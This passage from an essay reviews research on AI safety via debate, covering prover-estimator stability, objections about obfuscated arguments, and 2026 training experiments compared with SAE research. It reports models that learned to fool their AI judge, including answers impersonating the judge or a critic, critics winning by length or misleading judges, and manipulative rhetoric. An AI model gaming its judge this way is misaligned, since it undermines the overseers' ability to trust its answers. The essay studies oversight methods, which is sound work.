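The trouble comes when Alice is honest and gives, say, a correct proof with ten necessary steps. A dishonest Bob can claim that exactly one step is wrong and again give each a 90% chance of being right. He is completely wrong about the conclusion but only ten percentage points off on each step, so Alice gains little by correcting him. If he does the same in the next round, he is off by only one point.

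The protocol therefore needs Alice to have a stable argument, one whose conclusion doesn't depend too delicately on any of its parts. If each smaller claim has a probability of at most $\varepsilon$ of being wrong, the conclusion must satisfy

$$P(\text{conclusion changes}) \le \rho\,\varepsilon,$$

where a small $\rho$ means a stable argument. For the ten-step proof, $\rho$ is 10. Brown-Cohen and colleagues contrast this with a majority of scientific studies. If 400 of 600 studies find that a drug works, 100 of the 400 would have to be wrong to remove the majority, and $\rho$ is 4. A 1% chance of error in each study then gives at most a 4% chance that the majority disappears, even if the errors tend to occur together.

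The number of debates needed for a useful training signal grows roughly as $\rho^d$, where $d$ is the number of rounds. Over five rounds, that is about 1,000 debates if $\rho$ is 4 and about 100,000 if it is 10. The second figure is no better than choosing one of ten steps at random in every round. If Alice has no stable argument for a true claim, the protocol rejects the claim, but it still does not accept false ones. The assumption that such arguments exist is therefore necessary for usefulness but not for safety.

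### How much the repair changed

Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) presented the protocol in *Prover-Estimator Debate* on a forum for alignment researchers, and Barnes replied there. She was impressed by the mathematics but didn't think it should greatly change anyone's view of obfuscated arguments. Her original problem was to tell honest long arguments from dishonest ones, and the protocol rejects both kinds if they are unstable. She thought it did not solve her original examples. Irving agreed with her overall assessment. Jacob Pfau, another debate researcher, asked why the protocol shouldn't change people's views a lot, since many had thought that obfuscation might let false claims win.

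Both views are reasonable. The protocol addresses the danger that a judge will accept an obfuscated lie, but it sidesteps the objection that some truths have only fragile arguments. How much it helps depends on how many important questions have stable arguments, which Brown-Cohen and Irving say is unresolved. The easiest way to make an argument stable is to support it with many independent pieces of evidence, but a judge may not be able to tell whether they are independent. If three reports are each wrong 10% of the time, the majority is wrong 2.8% of the time when their errors are independent, but 10% of the time when all three copied the same source. A forum post, *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate’s stability construction*, develops this objection, though its author had not had a specialist check it.

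The repair has some merit by Lakatos's test because it makes a new prediction. If training works and the theorem's conditions hold, Alice's average score should show whether her answers are mostly right, even when nobody can check them directly.

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained language models to play the two roles on reading questions from the collection Parrish and colleagues had used. The models exploited weaknesses in the estimator or settled into uninformative play. Guan and Hou blame a structural mismatch between the game's incentives and the way models learn, and deny that scale alone explains the failure. But their models had only one billion parameters, and they trained the estimator only to give accurate probabilities, not to win the game in the theorem. They tried to meet the stability requirement by checking the final claims several times, which doesn't make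 the argument leading to those claims more stable. Their result counts against this implementation but is little evidence about the protocol.

### Training with debate in 2026

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment at Google DeepMind that used a simpler form of debate. The researchers trained a Gemini model to solve mathematics problems, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. Without debate, the model soon learned to fool the judge, and its scores kept rising while its answers got worse. Nearly a third of the way through training, about 90% of its answers contained remarks that impersonated the judge or an imaginary critic.

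In the debate version, the same model also learned to criticise its own solutions, and the judge read each criticism before deciding. Accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% with training on the correct answers. Accuracy then stayed near its peak as training continued, which matters more than the peak itself because a developer who can't check the answers wouldn't know when to stop training.

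Kenton and colleagues call this a positive update on debate, but they had to restrict the critic to make it work. In early runs without a word limit, the critic won almost every time by writing at length. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain subtle errors. Kenton and colleagues think fooling the judge is probably the default result of debate training unless developers restrict the players. The word limits are a practical fix to the implementation, but they mostly avoid the problem that the judge favors long criticisms over good ones.

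Another of their experiments bears more directly on the core assumption. They rewarded a critic for convincing the judge of the truth, whether the solution was right or wrong, and the critic improved only slowly. The same model could learn to tell right solutions from wrong ones, so knowing that an answer was wrong was evidently not enough to convince the judge.

In a similar 2026 experiment by Wells and colleagues, accuracy rose but the critic increasingly misled the judge. Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference to that study's easier problems and its limits on the model's reasoning. As with SAEs, researchers who favour a method explain an unfavourable result by its set-up, but Kenton and colleagues had at least run the experiment with harder problems and a stronger model.

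Elasky and colleagues tried to predict when debate will help. They tested five pairs of a stronger debater and a weaker judge on programming and logic problems, with nothing hidden from the judge. Debate clearly improved the judge's verdicts for three pairs and made no difference for the other two. It helped only if the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Developers can measure both conditions before relying on debate, so they can use this explanation to predict whether debate will help a new pair of models. But the researchers found the pattern in only five pairs, and they present it as a hypothesis.

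They also found that further rounds of argument after the critic's opening statement made no measurable difference. If this holds more widely, a single criticism provides most of the benefit, at least when the debaters are not being trained. But Kenton and colleagues found that a rebuttal helped during training when they deliberately weakened the judge.

Results with people are also mixed. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people to choose between two statements about unfamiliar scientific and technological developments. About half the participants began with a false general belief about the topic. Reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while hearing from a single AI adviser did not improve it. Among AI judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from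 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9% after debate, but that fall could have been due to chance.

The improvement for people is substantial, but guessing would give 50%. Barnes argues that experiments should test whether debate gives the right answer with very high reliability, not whether it beats a baseline by a statistically significant margin. By her standard, 57.6% is far too low. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) also found that manipulative rhetoric draws human judges towards the side that uses it, whether or not that side is right.

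### Why some of debate's failures are easier to place

| Disappointment | Level | Response | New prediction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither debater can find the flaw in a long argument | Core assumption | Prover–estimator debate | Yes, but without a strong test so far |
| Arguments don't help people with reading questions | Implementation | More turns, then longer debates about a hidden story | Two turns failed; longer debates with the story hidden succeeded |
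| Debate often adds little when the judge can see everything | Method | Use a critic who is better than the judge, and a judge who checks | Yes, from a pattern in five pairs of models |
| Critics learn to fool the judge | Implementation, and perhaps the core assumption | Word limits | Hardly; the limits mainly avoid the problem |

As with SAEs, none of these failures led the researchers involved to give up the wider agenda, and those who favoured the method usually blamed the set-up first. The main difference is that debate researchers could state their assumption more precisely. Irving and colleagues had defined the players, the moves and the judge's powers, so a single example was enough to show that the assumption fails when debaters have limited computing power. There was no need to ask whether it would have held with a bigger model or better training data.

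Precision also made the theorem easier to repair. The first version of the 2025 theorem defined stability using the probability of each smaller claim given the others, when it should have used the probability of each claim by itself. Three other researchers found the mistake, corrected it and joined the revised paper, dated July 2026, as co-authors. Theorists can also ask new questions within the same framework, such as how much of a debate a judge has to read. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) shows that under ideal conditions the judge can read very little of it.

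No comparable theorem or counterexample could settle whether a language model's activity consists of features, because researchers haven't agreed on what a feature is. When a latent for Einstein splits into parts in a larger dictionary, one researcher can conclude that "Einstein" was never a feature, and another that the larger dictionary has broken up a real one. Some SAE results, such as the calculation that explains absorption, are as exact as debate theory, but they concern the training objective rather than what a model represents. Debate researchers can also test their method on mathematics problems with known answers, but nobody has a list of a real model's features to check SAEs against.

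This advantage is limited to the idealised game. No theorem can show that people will recognise a good refutation, or that training will find the strategies that have been proved to exist. On those points, researchers have to interpret experiments with particular models, judges and word limits, and they disagree in much the same way as people who study SAEs. But they can measure some of what they disagree about. For example, Pfau has suggested estimating how often stable arguments exist by running debates about whether a textbook uses one theorem to prove another, in which only the debaters can see the proof.
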